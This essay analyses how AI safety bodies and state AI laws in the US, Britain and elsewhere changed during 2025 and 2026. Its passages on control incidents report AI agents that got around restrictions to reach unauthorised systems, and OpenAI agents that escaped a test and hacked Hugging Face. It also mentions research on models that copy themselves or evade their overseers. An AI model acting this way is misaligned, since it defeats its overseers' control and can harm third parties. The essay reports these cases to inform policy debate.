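1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop classified benchmarks of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that decision.
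3. If the model counts, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of improving the security of critical infrastructure.

All of this is voluntary. The order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

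The order requires the agencies to consult the Commerce Secretary, through NIST's director, while they design the scheme. But the NSA's director does not have to consult either official about whether a model is covered. Since 2025, the centre's mandate had let it lead only unclassified evaluations, and this order made the most sensitive cyber tests classified. The centre's formal place in government did not change, but the NSA, a much larger and more secretive agency, took over one of its main subjects.

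There are good reasons to classify some of these tests. A detailed account of how a model broke into a power company's network would help an attacker do the same, and developers could train their models to do well on benchmarks they had seen. The NSA also knows things about foreign hackers that NIST does not. But classification also prevents outsiders from checking the results or finding out whether officials ignored them. The secrecy also extended beyond the tests. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework, but it released neither the document nor the testing metrics and gave no date for companies to start using it, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

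The benchmarks cover only cyber abilities. The order sets up no equivalent process for biological or chemical weapons, which remain on the centre's list.

### The government holds back three models

That June, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. Export controls normally govern what a company may sell or send abroad, but this directive effectively forced Anthropic to take both models off the market, according to InternetUA, a Ukrainian technology news site. Lutnick lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, after saying he was satisfied with Anthropic's security plans. The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6, then approved it before Fall resigned in July.

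The restrictions are evidence that the race against China has not led Washington to drop every check on American companies. The government had called regulation a threat to American leadership, yet it took two of the world's most capable models, both American, off the market. That same month, the president signed an order disclaiming any new licensing requirement. Companies that saw this may not regard the next request for early access as entirely voluntary.

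The centre and its evaluations apparently had little influence on the outcome. Transformer reports that Fall received a briefing on the Anthropic model's technical capabilities, and that his office seems to have tested the model days before it went offline. Fall also held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. But the outcome depended on a struggle among people close to the president, including former AI adviser David Sacks, chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic to reopen access.

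The government's power to compel grew in 2026, but the centre's did not. The Commerce Department showed that it could stop a model from reaching customers, and the people who used that power did not have to wait for a technical finding or explain how one affected their decision. A safety institute without legal powers usually depends on its advice being good enough to follow. Here the government had both the advice and the power to enforce it, but the advice seems to have had little connection to how the power was used.

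The companies' documents also suggest that the centre had a small role. According to Transformer, the safety information that OpenAI published on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published on Mythos and Fable lists several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that the US centre found. The American testers may have found problems that the companies could not describe in public, so the lists are weak evidence of the quality of their work, though better evidence of how much of it outsiders could see.

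### The halt to publication

In May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the centre. According to Transformer, the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments that month. This was the clearest change so far in what the centre was free to publish.

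Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on 26 June in a letter to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Senator Budd's office (2026) sent copies to the heads of several departments and the NSA. Budd praised the NSA's expertise, said the agency and the centre should work together, and asked the administration to let the centre publish "to the extent possible", but he did not ask for the classified tests to be opened up.

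Budd defended the centre's right to publish partly with race rhetoric, which other politicians had used against safeguards. He wrote of "our fight to maintain American leadership in AI" and credited the centre with showing the public how Chinese models compared with American ones. He cited both DeepSeek evaluations and argued that the findings on security flaws helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He also said that open findings help other researchers and the companies that build benchmarks.

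This argument is strongest, though, for reports that make Chinese models look bad. A report that an American model could help someone make a nerve agent would be at least as useful to the public, but a politician who cares mainly about American leadership has less reason to want it published.

The centre's next publications fit that pattern. NIST's list includes assessments of two models from the Chinese company Z.ai, GLM-5.2, which was released on 16 June, a week after the Journal's report, and GLM-5.3, which was released in August. Between them is joint work with the British institute. So the halt was only partial, and the two assessments of particular models that followed it both covered Chinese products. The administration may have restricted only reports on American models, or officials may have approved reports one at a time. No published order showed which.

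Even a selective halt makes the results the centre still publishes less useful. If it can publish failures by Chinese models but not by American ones, its comparisons will look like advertising to foreign governments and customers, however carefully its staff run the tests. When the centre reports no failure by an American model, readers can't tell whether the model passed or the centre withheld the result. A good published result for an American model is also weaker evidence when readers don't know that the centre would have published a bad one.

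### Super Intelligence

Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports that in autumn 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". By 30 September, NIST had applied the new term to its main AI page, *Super intelligence* (2017). By 20 October, the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). We can infer less about the centre from this second renaming than from the first, because the order applied to every agency. The six tasks on the centre's page now refer to "SI systems", which include the same models as before.

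The new vocabulary leaves the US government with no obvious term for superintelligence in the researchers' sense, because "Super Intelligence" now also covers a chatbot that helps with homework. Anyone who searches American documents for work on superintelligence will also find a lot of ordinary product testing.

The reorganisation at the White House mattered more. At the end of September Trump hosted the heads of the largest AI companies and announced that they had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. The administration did not say how it would monitor compliance. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology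 officer and the head of the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and Wiles.

Trump said the force would ensure "that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and protect the interests of all Americans. It would consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others. None of the members named in the Fortune article comes from NIST or the Commerce Department. The force may still use the centre's work, but the centre's role was unclear by then, because the NSA had the classified benchmarks, the companies had promised to police themselves, and an intelligence chief was coordinating policy.

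### Reporting to the White House

On 8 November the Associated Press published an investigation of the centre, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, said that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which the article does not name. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre and instead pointed to the new force and to a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science and technology advisers.

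Critics told the Associated Press that the arrangement could politicise decisions on matters from cybersecurity to bioweapons, and that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could make the centre more prominent and perhaps bring it more money.

Events in June give some support to the more hopeful reading. People around the president decided what to do about Mythos and Fable, and the centre's test results barely affected them. A safety institute's independence has little value if nobody with power reads its reports. If the centre's staff had direct access to the people around the president, they might at least be heard before the next decision.

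But most of the evidence favours the critics. Even when the centre formally answered to NIST, the White House had already removed one director, and the administration had stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. A direct line would make such interference easier, and an informal one would leave less of a record. If a White House official asked a tester to soften a finding, Congress might have no written instruction to request. The promised benefits had also not arrived by November, when the centre still had no permanent director and the same small budget. A public finding that embarrassed an American company, or a release decision that followed the centre's advice, would be a good reason to revise this judgement.

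The Associated Press also reported that the centre had "stopped publishing its research". This is too broad, because on 20 October the centre, the NSA, CISA and other agencies issued voluntary guidance on what to do when an AI agent gets out of control during training or testing. NSA (2026) defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant real-world actions that its user did not intend. Examples include an agent that gets around restrictions to reach an unauthorised system, and one that breaks into a computer through a flaw it has discovered. The guidance sets out ten practices for preparing for, containing and reporting such incidents.

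This is the loss-of-control problem on a small scale. The centre helped write guidance on it with two security agencies, though it could have used its security mandate as a reason to drop the subject. By then, reports of agents escaping their makers' control had alarmed the public, so officials could hardly deny that the risk was demonstrable. The narrower mandate seems to have let the centre take up a safety risk once there had been enough incidents. That is better than excluding the risk for good, but rather late for a body meant to give early warning.

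The centre stayed active in chemistry and biology too. On 28 October FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported on DualChem, a Scale AI benchmark that should help agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry. On 24 November the centre released a draft guide to measuring uplift, which usually means how much better people do a task with AI than without it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until 22 February 2027. An uplift study might give one group of volunteers a model and another only the internet, then compare how far each gets with a difficult laboratory task.

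Methods like these help other testers, including those inside companies. They do not tell the public how a particular American model performed.

### Money and the bills in Congress

Reported figures for the centre's budget differ because some include a loan. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, which is the figure the Associated Press uses. Transformer puts the centre's funding at about $15 million because it adds half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which the centre receives over two years. For the same reason, the Associated Press reports that the British institute's budget is eight times the American one, while Transformer reports that it is almost six times. The extra $5 million a year comes from a temporary source, so it does not show that Congress has permanently raised the budget.

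Some members of Congress want to give the centre more money and establish it in law, so that a Commerce Secretary could no longer rewrite its mandate by press release. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved Republican Jay Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, which would put the centre in statute and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032. The bill would also rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, restoring the initials CAISI but replacing "Standards" with "Security". The full House and the Senate would still need to pass the bill, and Congress would have to appropriate the money separately because an authorisation only permits spending.

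Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient". Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that he proposed $100 million a year and then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know how much the centre needed. Transformer's explanation is that a House rule stopped the committee from going above $20 million. Both explanations could be true. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he supported a higher figure but did not want it to endanger the bill. Obernolte also tried to remove a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire, but withdrew that amendment too.

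The bill requires a study of whether the centre should move from NIST to another part of the Commerce Department or become a separate agency within the department, and whether it needs more powers. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State. They worry about a dual mandate at the department level, since the Commerce Department's main job is to promote economic growth and a serious finding about a leading AI company could interfere with that. The Energy Department has nuclear weapons laboratories and supercomputers, and would probably be less concerned about the company's share price. But a move would take time and perhaps lose the centre some staff, and the White House could still influence any of these departments.

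Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan have proposed the more ambitious Great American AI Act. Their discussion draft would authorise $100 million for the centre and move it out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. The centre would license and oversee private organisations that audit AI models, and frontier developers would have to hire one of these organisations. This would make the centre much more like a regulator. The draft would also override many state AI laws. Transformer reports that by summer 2026, Democratic objections to that part had left the draft with almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. Its sponsors were trying to pass parts of it separately.

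OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A respected government tester could reassure OpenAI's customers and make a patchwork of state rules look less necessary, and the company would still have the final say over its own releases under either bill. Even the Great American AI Act would let developers ignore their auditors' recommendations.

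## Did Britain and other governments follow the same path?

Britain dropped the word "safety" from its institute's name almost four months before the United States did. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after Vice President Vance's speech in Paris. Despite the similar name changes, the two institutes' mandates, funding and freedom to publish have since become very different.

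### What Kyle announced

In Munich, Kyle said that national security and protection from crime would become founding principles of Britain's approach to AI. He gave the AI Security Institute a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and its first subjects included AI-made images of child sexual abuse. The UK government said in its press release that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In the same release, Kyle promised that "the work of the AI Security Institute won't change", and the institute's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start.

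In a letter ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, that other parts of his department would handle the work on bias, through a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and a programme to help businesses adopt AI responsibly. He had also told the institute to take the lead in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He named no country, but DeepSeek had released R1 for anyone to download a month before.

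Kyle had dropped the word "safety", but at the end of the letter he still warned about the most serious danger it had covered. Citing the *International AI Safety Report*, he wrote that some risks might come "from the models themselves" rather than from malicious people, and that Britain must not ignore them.

*AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle's written statement to Parliament on the same day, comes closest to race rhetoric of any of these documents. He called on the democratic world to rally "to maintain our leadership in AI", but he named no rival and was arguing for more testing of models. He also wrote that the new name reflected the priorities the institute's staff had "always focussed on".

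### Did the work stay the same?

On bias, it did not. In 2023 ministers had included biased outputs among the harms that the institute would study, so "always" was at best an exaggeration. The other programmes that Kyle mentioned don't replace that work. A competition can fund a fairer recruitment tool, but it doesn't give anyone access to an unreleased model to test how that model treats job applicants with foreign names.

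Some of the press expected much bigger losses. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* predicted that the institute would drop bias, free speech "and the risks of AI" and turn to cybersecurity and crime. By mid-2026, the AI Security Institute was listing seven examples of its research areas. Only two clearly match the new name, cyber misuse and the safeguards that prevent misuse. Three are about what a model might do without any criminal involved: alignment (whether AI systems behave as intended), control (how to oversee one that doesn't) and autonomy (whether a model can copy itself or evade its overseers). The other two are AI's influence on people's views and society's resilience as AI spreads.

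Those examples do not include criminal misuse, although the technology minister Baroness Lloyd had named it in October 2025 as one of the institute's subjects. Her written answer to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (Lloyd, 2025), also listed "risks from autonomous systems".

The institute also kept spending on alignment, which suggests that its concerns extended beyond hacking and fraud. In summer 2025 the UK government launched the Alignment Project, which the institute leads and which offers researchers grants of up to £1 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million and had made its first awards to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

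The institute's links with defence and intelligence are stronger than they were, though it is hard to say how much of this began with the renaming in Munich. Adam Beaumont, the interim director in mid-2026, had been chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In October 2026 the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre joined the Cabinet Office in issuing *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). But Kyle wrote to Onwurah that the institute's scientists were already working closely with the defence ministry's laboratory, so the renaming may have publicised that link more than it created it.

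In mid-2026 the institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, several times the US centre's budget. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute another £120 million. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said a new biosecurity laboratory in the same package would "ensure Britain leads the world in AI safety and security". American politicians have mostly cited leadership as a reason for less oversight, but Narayan cited it in support of funding more.

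Outsiders can also see more of the British institute's results, beyond the credits OpenAI and Anthropic gave it in their safety documents. In autumn 2026 the AI Security Institute featured a comparison of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. On cyber tasks, the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 that gap had been six to ten months. Another featured study, published in Science, examined how chatbots persuade people, which a director with a narrow view of "security" could easily have refused to fund.

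On 29 November 2026, the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July. It told him it believed, though it was highly uncertain, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also quotes its judgement that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham had the letter published the next day and read its conclusion to a parliamentary committee.

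This contrasts sharply with the halt to publication at the US centre. But Burnham wanted this warning in public because he was asking other countries for an agreement on AI, so the letter is weak evidence of what would happen to a finding he disliked.

Published accounts disagree about how the renaming changed the institute's mandate. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) treats it as part of a narrowing of safety institutes' remits. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) describes a broader mandate that added cyber threats to the original focus on frontier models. Both are partly right, because the institute dropped its work on bias and took on crime. Kyle's promise that the work wouldn't change has held up well for the risks that could kill large numbers of people.

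By late 2026 ministers were using the word "safety" again. Narayan gave a speech in October titled *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), and Burnham wanted the G20, the group of large economies that Britain would chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety.

### Testers without a statute

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the Munich announcement for reasons unrelated to bias. She worried that the armed forces would adopt frontier models, and that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security would clear those models before they were ready. She wanted evaluators to be independent of industry partnerships.

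From the first day, the government made it hard to insulate the institute from AI companies. The press release that renamed it also announced a partnership with Anthropic on using AI in public services. OpenAI has since put £5.6 million into the Alignment Project, and Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business also support it. The institute needs these companies for access and for part of its grant money, so it falls well short of the insulation Khlaaf asked for. None of this shows that a British tester treated a company leniently.

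A statute could reduce that dependence by giving the institute a right to demand access. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* reports that Kyle told technology executives soon after taking office in 2024 that an AI bill would turn the institute into an "arm's length government body". No such bill has appeared. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the institute would get statutory powers. The junior minister Feryal Clark replied in *AI Security Institute* (2025) that most AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use", which means the medicines regulator would oversee a medical chatbot and the financial regulator would oversee a lending model. In December, an MP called the lack of a bill "profoundly disappointing" in Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025).

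Ministers kept to this position as the incidents got worse. In July 2026 a peer reminded the House of Lords that the institute could not compel companies to engage with it, and a minister replied that the government would "legislate where we need to" (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The same month, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In September the government declined to support a bill to ban superintelligent AI but did not rule out narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026).

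In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British oversight, including no statutory powers to access models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to stop a dangerous system. The committee had struggled even to meet the institute. Its chair, Liam Byrne, complained to the institute's director that a request from July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months (*Business and Trade Committee meeting*, 2026).

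On 6 December, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected calls for compulsory independent testing. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that he thought Britain might lose access to technology that other countries develop if it legislated alone. This differs from the race argument because Reynolds was worried about losing access to foreign technology, not about losing a lead in frontier models, which Britain does not have.

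He had some reason for concern. A peer told the Lords in another debate, transcribed by Westminster Brief, that in June 2026 the US government gave Anthropic less than 90 minutes to make Mythos and Fable unavailable to anyone who was not a US citizen. But Britain had no testing law at the time, so holding back from regulation had not protected its access. Reynolds's position is also hard to reconcile with the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published a week before, in which Burnham called for an international agreement that lets independent experts check developers' work. The two positions are compatible only if other countries sign such an agreement.

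Without a statute, ministers can also move the institute as they please. In July 2026 the government abolished the technology department and split its work among three others, and the institute went to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* reported that general AI policy was going there too. The US centre also moved closer to its head of government that year. The British move took the institute out of a department that had promoted the AI industry, but Narayan holds posts in both the Cabinet Office and the business department, so some of the dual mandate remains.

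### Summits, a refusal and a network

The names of the international meetings changed too. The 2023 meeting at Bletchley Park was called the AI Safety Summit, the February 2025 meeting in Paris the AI Action Summit, and the February 2026 meeting in Delhi the AI Impact Summit. Seth and Sankarapu accept that each change had its own cause, but they see a common shift away from testing for catastrophic risks as the main public theme. Each host picks its own title, and France and India both wanted to attract investment and show what AI could do for their people. The titles are a poor guide to what governments did at the meetings. Britain, for example, used the AI Impact Summit to announce the first Alignment Project grants.

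In Paris, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused. The British government said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. *Computing* took the refusal as a hint that Britain, like the United States, would pursue innovation without regulation. Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* discusses the refusal alongside the institute's renaming three days later, and describes controversy over signs that the government was losing interest in AI safety.

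The American and British governments gave quite different reasons for not signing the statement. Vance had attacked excessive regulation, while the British complained that the statement was too vague and said too little about security. A government could refuse to sign it and still want every frontier model tested. British ministers may also have wanted to please a new American president, but nothing they published shows whether they did.

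The safety institutes' network made a similar change, dropping "safety" from its name. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose members included Britain, the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the EU. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes the members' methods but not their purpose, which presumably made it easier for the American centre to stay. The network continued to meet, and a minister told the Lords in July 2026 that the British institute had coordinated a meeting the week before, where members worked on shared ways of testing models.

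### Six other governments

The European Union weakened some of its rules while giving its oversight body more to do. On 11 February 2025, the day of Vance's speech, the European Commission listed its proposed AI Liability Directive for withdrawal, saying it saw no prospect of agreement on the text. The directive would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation in court. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. It said the technical standards companies needed were not ready and it wanted to reduce the burden on European business. The Parliament and member states later accepted a delay.

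The same proposal would put the AI Office in charge of more systems, including those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It did not change the Commission's power to fine makers of general-purpose models, which began in August 2026. The AI Office, the body closest to a safety institute, therefore gained power while the rest of the AI Act was delayed.

Canada planned to create an oversight body, the AI and Data Commissioner, but the bill died in January 2025 when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament during a political crisis unrelated to AI. Evan Solomon, the AI minister in the next government, said in June 2025 that Canada would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation and more on the economic benefits. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, which had opened in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, remained open after the bill died.

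Japan passed an AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The act created a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and contains no fines. The government explained the act by saying that Japan was behind in developing and using AI, and that many Japanese people were anxious about the technology. Japan's AI Safety Institute had opened in February 2024, and in December 2025 the government planned to give it more staff.

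South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives the country's AI Safety Institute a basis in law, which neither the British institute nor the US centre has. The government said it would wait at least a year before imposing fines so that companies could prepare.

India announced an AI Safety Institute on 30 January 2025, two weeks before Kyle went to Munich, and built it as a network of universities and research bodies. The guidelines the government released that November include "innovation over restraint" among their principles. They propose no general AI law, on the grounds that existing laws already cover many of the harms.

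At the Paris summit, China presented its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. The association brings together existing universities and laboratories to deal with those institutes, and it has no power over companies. That power belongs mainly to the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which requires a security assessment before a company offers a chatbot to the public. In September 2025, a new version of China's national framework for AI risks gave more attention to loss of human control. Officials say such measures are needed to balance development with *anquan*, which means both safety and security.

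None of these six governments gave beating a named rival as its reason, though several worried about falling behind, and the EU, Canada and India all described regulation as a burden to limit. But four of the six founded or kept an institute with "safety" in its name after Britain and the United States dropped the word. Australia chose that name for a new institute in late 2025.

### One Chinese word for two ideas

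Although *anquan* covers both safety and security, Zhao stresses that Chinese engineers understand the difference. They lack a general word for each idea, so they use compounds such as "functional *anquan*" for brakes that must not fail, and "information *anquan*" and "network *anquan*" for protection against intruders. Lawmakers and standards bodies have written these compounds into statutes and national standards, and universities have built courses around them, so they are very hard to change. A writer who needs a broader term can only use *anquan*.

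Zhao proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and adopting *anbao*, a word already used for bodyguards and embassy protection, for security. He would leave official names unchanged. To explain why the distinction matters, he cites a rule of thumb from the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby that safety is about the harm a system does to its surroundings, while security is about the harm its surroundings do to the system. The two often overlap, as when a hacker disables a train's brakes. If an engineer writes only "*anquan* problem" in a review, colleagues may check the brakes for faults without asking who could get into the software.

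His opening example is Britain's renaming of its AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute. In English, the change suggested that the institute had a new job. Chinese translators usually use the same word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security", so the institute's Chinese name would normally stay the same.

This makes names useless for tracking Chinese oversight, since Beijing could move a body from preventing accidents to catching spies without changing its name. The only reliable comparison is between tasks. If a Chinese assessor blocks one chatbot because it explains how to make a nerve agent and another because it criticises the Communist Party, both decisions count as *anquan*, but only the first resembles the British institute's work.

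## How has the race argument been used on other regulators and on state laws?

State AI laws and the older federal regulators are harder to change than a safety institute that was not established by statute. A state law stays in force until the state repeals it, a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it, and Congress set the basic duties of agencies such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission by law. Anyone who wants to weaken these laws or agencies so that America can beat China therefore has to persuade a legislature or a court, or bypass both.

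### Why the states regulate AI

Preemption means that a national law or order overrides state or local laws on the same matter. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so it overrides state laws that conflict with it. Congress can also decide how much states may regulate. For example, it lets states require higher pay than the federal minimum wage but not lower, and it barred them from regulating airline fares at all. Even when Congress has written nothing about preemption, a judge may find that a state law conflicts with a federal one, which lawyers call implied preemption.

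There has been little federal AI law to override state laws. In July 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, told the Senate that "this body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology," according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. She listed several bills that Congress had failed to pass and said that the states had acted instead.

The state laws differ a great deal. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 dealt with discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. A company that complains about "state AI laws" may mean either kind, or a ban on deepfakes.

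### The ten-year moratorium

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of President Trump's budget bill. Abiri notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that supporters warned the United States would lose the AI arms race to China without it. The moratorium included no federal rules to replace the state ones, so a state such as Colorado would have had to stop enforcing its law even if Congress never passed a replacement.

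The bill went through a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a measure with a simple majority, but only if it concerns money. To comply, senators led by Ted Cruz linked the moratorium to federal internet grants. Axios (2025) reported that this troubled some Republicans, who did not want to put popular grants at risk and thought their own states had good AI laws.

Cruz and his allies argued that the freeze was needed to keep the United States ahead of China, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, made the same case after the vote. "The United States is in a global race with countries like China," he told StateScoop, and it would not win by shackling its companies with conflicting state rules. Both men used race rhetoric, but neither appears to have estimated how many weeks or months any state law would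 delay an American developer.

Blackburn replied that Congress could not block the states from protecting their citizens until it had passed its own laws on children's safety and online privacy. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said that Congress "can't just run over good state consumer protection laws", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Scraps AI Moratorium* (2025). Cantwell also wanted America to beat China, but she rejected the conclusion that Cruz drew from the race. Many Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators also opposed the moratorium, as Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* reports.

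Cruz and Blackburn briefly agreed on a five-year version of the moratorium with exceptions for child safety and for a Tennessee law that protects musicians from AI copies of their voices. Blackburn dropped the deal in less than a day, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. The tally overstates the opposition, because Cruz voted for removal once the compromise had failed, and he claimed that the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stood by it. The budget bill then passed only because Vice President Vance broke a tie, so its supporters had good reason not to risk its defeat over a side issue.

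Cruz blamed the defeat on people and groups who he said "hated the moratorium", including China, according to PBS.

### An order to sue the states

By November 2025 Republicans were trying again, as Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported. They failed to get preemption into the annual defence bill. On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set his officials to work on state laws without waiting for Congress. The text is in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It contains several instructions:

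- The Attorney General must set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Secretary must publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. States on the list lose access to part of the remaining federal broadband money, as far as the law allows.
- Other agencies must consider withholding discretionary grants from states that pass or enforce such laws.
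- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that overrides conflicting state rules, and the Federal Trade Commission must explain when its own statute does so.
- Two presidential advisers must draft a preemption bill for Congress, leaving alone state laws on child safety, most data-centre matters and states' own use of AI.

Trump wrote in the order that America was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that its companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win. He also complained that fifty sets of state rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups, that some state laws force ideological bias into models, and that some apply beyond the state's borders.

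The first complaint is relevant to a race, but it fits some laws much better than others. Colorado's original act covered a wide range of businesses. The main duties in California's SB 53 fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they mostly don't affect start-ups. The complaint about ideological bias doesn't depend on whether China has an AI industry. A leaked draft of the order criticised both states' laws, according to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*, but the signed version names only Colorado's.

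An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, made much the same point. But the president can make a state law expensive to keep. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026) reported in June that, six months after the order, states were increasingly regulating AI anyway.

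Colorado did scale back its AI Act. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the act, and on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits may have hurried the legislature, but Polis had criticised the original act when he signed it in 2024, and legislators had already postponed it before Trump's order.

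On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, voted 2–0 to seek comments on the policy statement that Trump had ordered. Its legal theory is based on the federal ban on deceptive business practices. Under this theory, customers expect accurate answers from an AI system, so a developer may be deceiving them if a state law pushes it to alter accurate answers to avoid disadvantaging a protected group and it doesn't tell them. The state law would then require what federal law forbids, and would be "impliedly preempted" wherever the two conflict. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in the announcement (FTC, 2026) that the final policy would advance Trump's goal of "global dominance in artificial intelligence".

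*Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) pointed out that Colorado had already repealed the AI Act that the FTC used as its example. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, objected that the FTC cannot preempt state laws that Congress has left in place, and that the statement would violate the First Amendment by letting officials decide which AI answers are accurate enough. Letting officials judge accuracy would also give the FTC a new reason to investigate AI companies, even though the proposal is part of a campaign against burdensome regulation.

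### The bills of 2026

On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In June, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026), it offered a trade in which Congress would block state AI laws and also pass federal laws on children's online safety, age verification and digital copies of people's voices and faces. Blackburn had demanded roughly these protections a year earlier.

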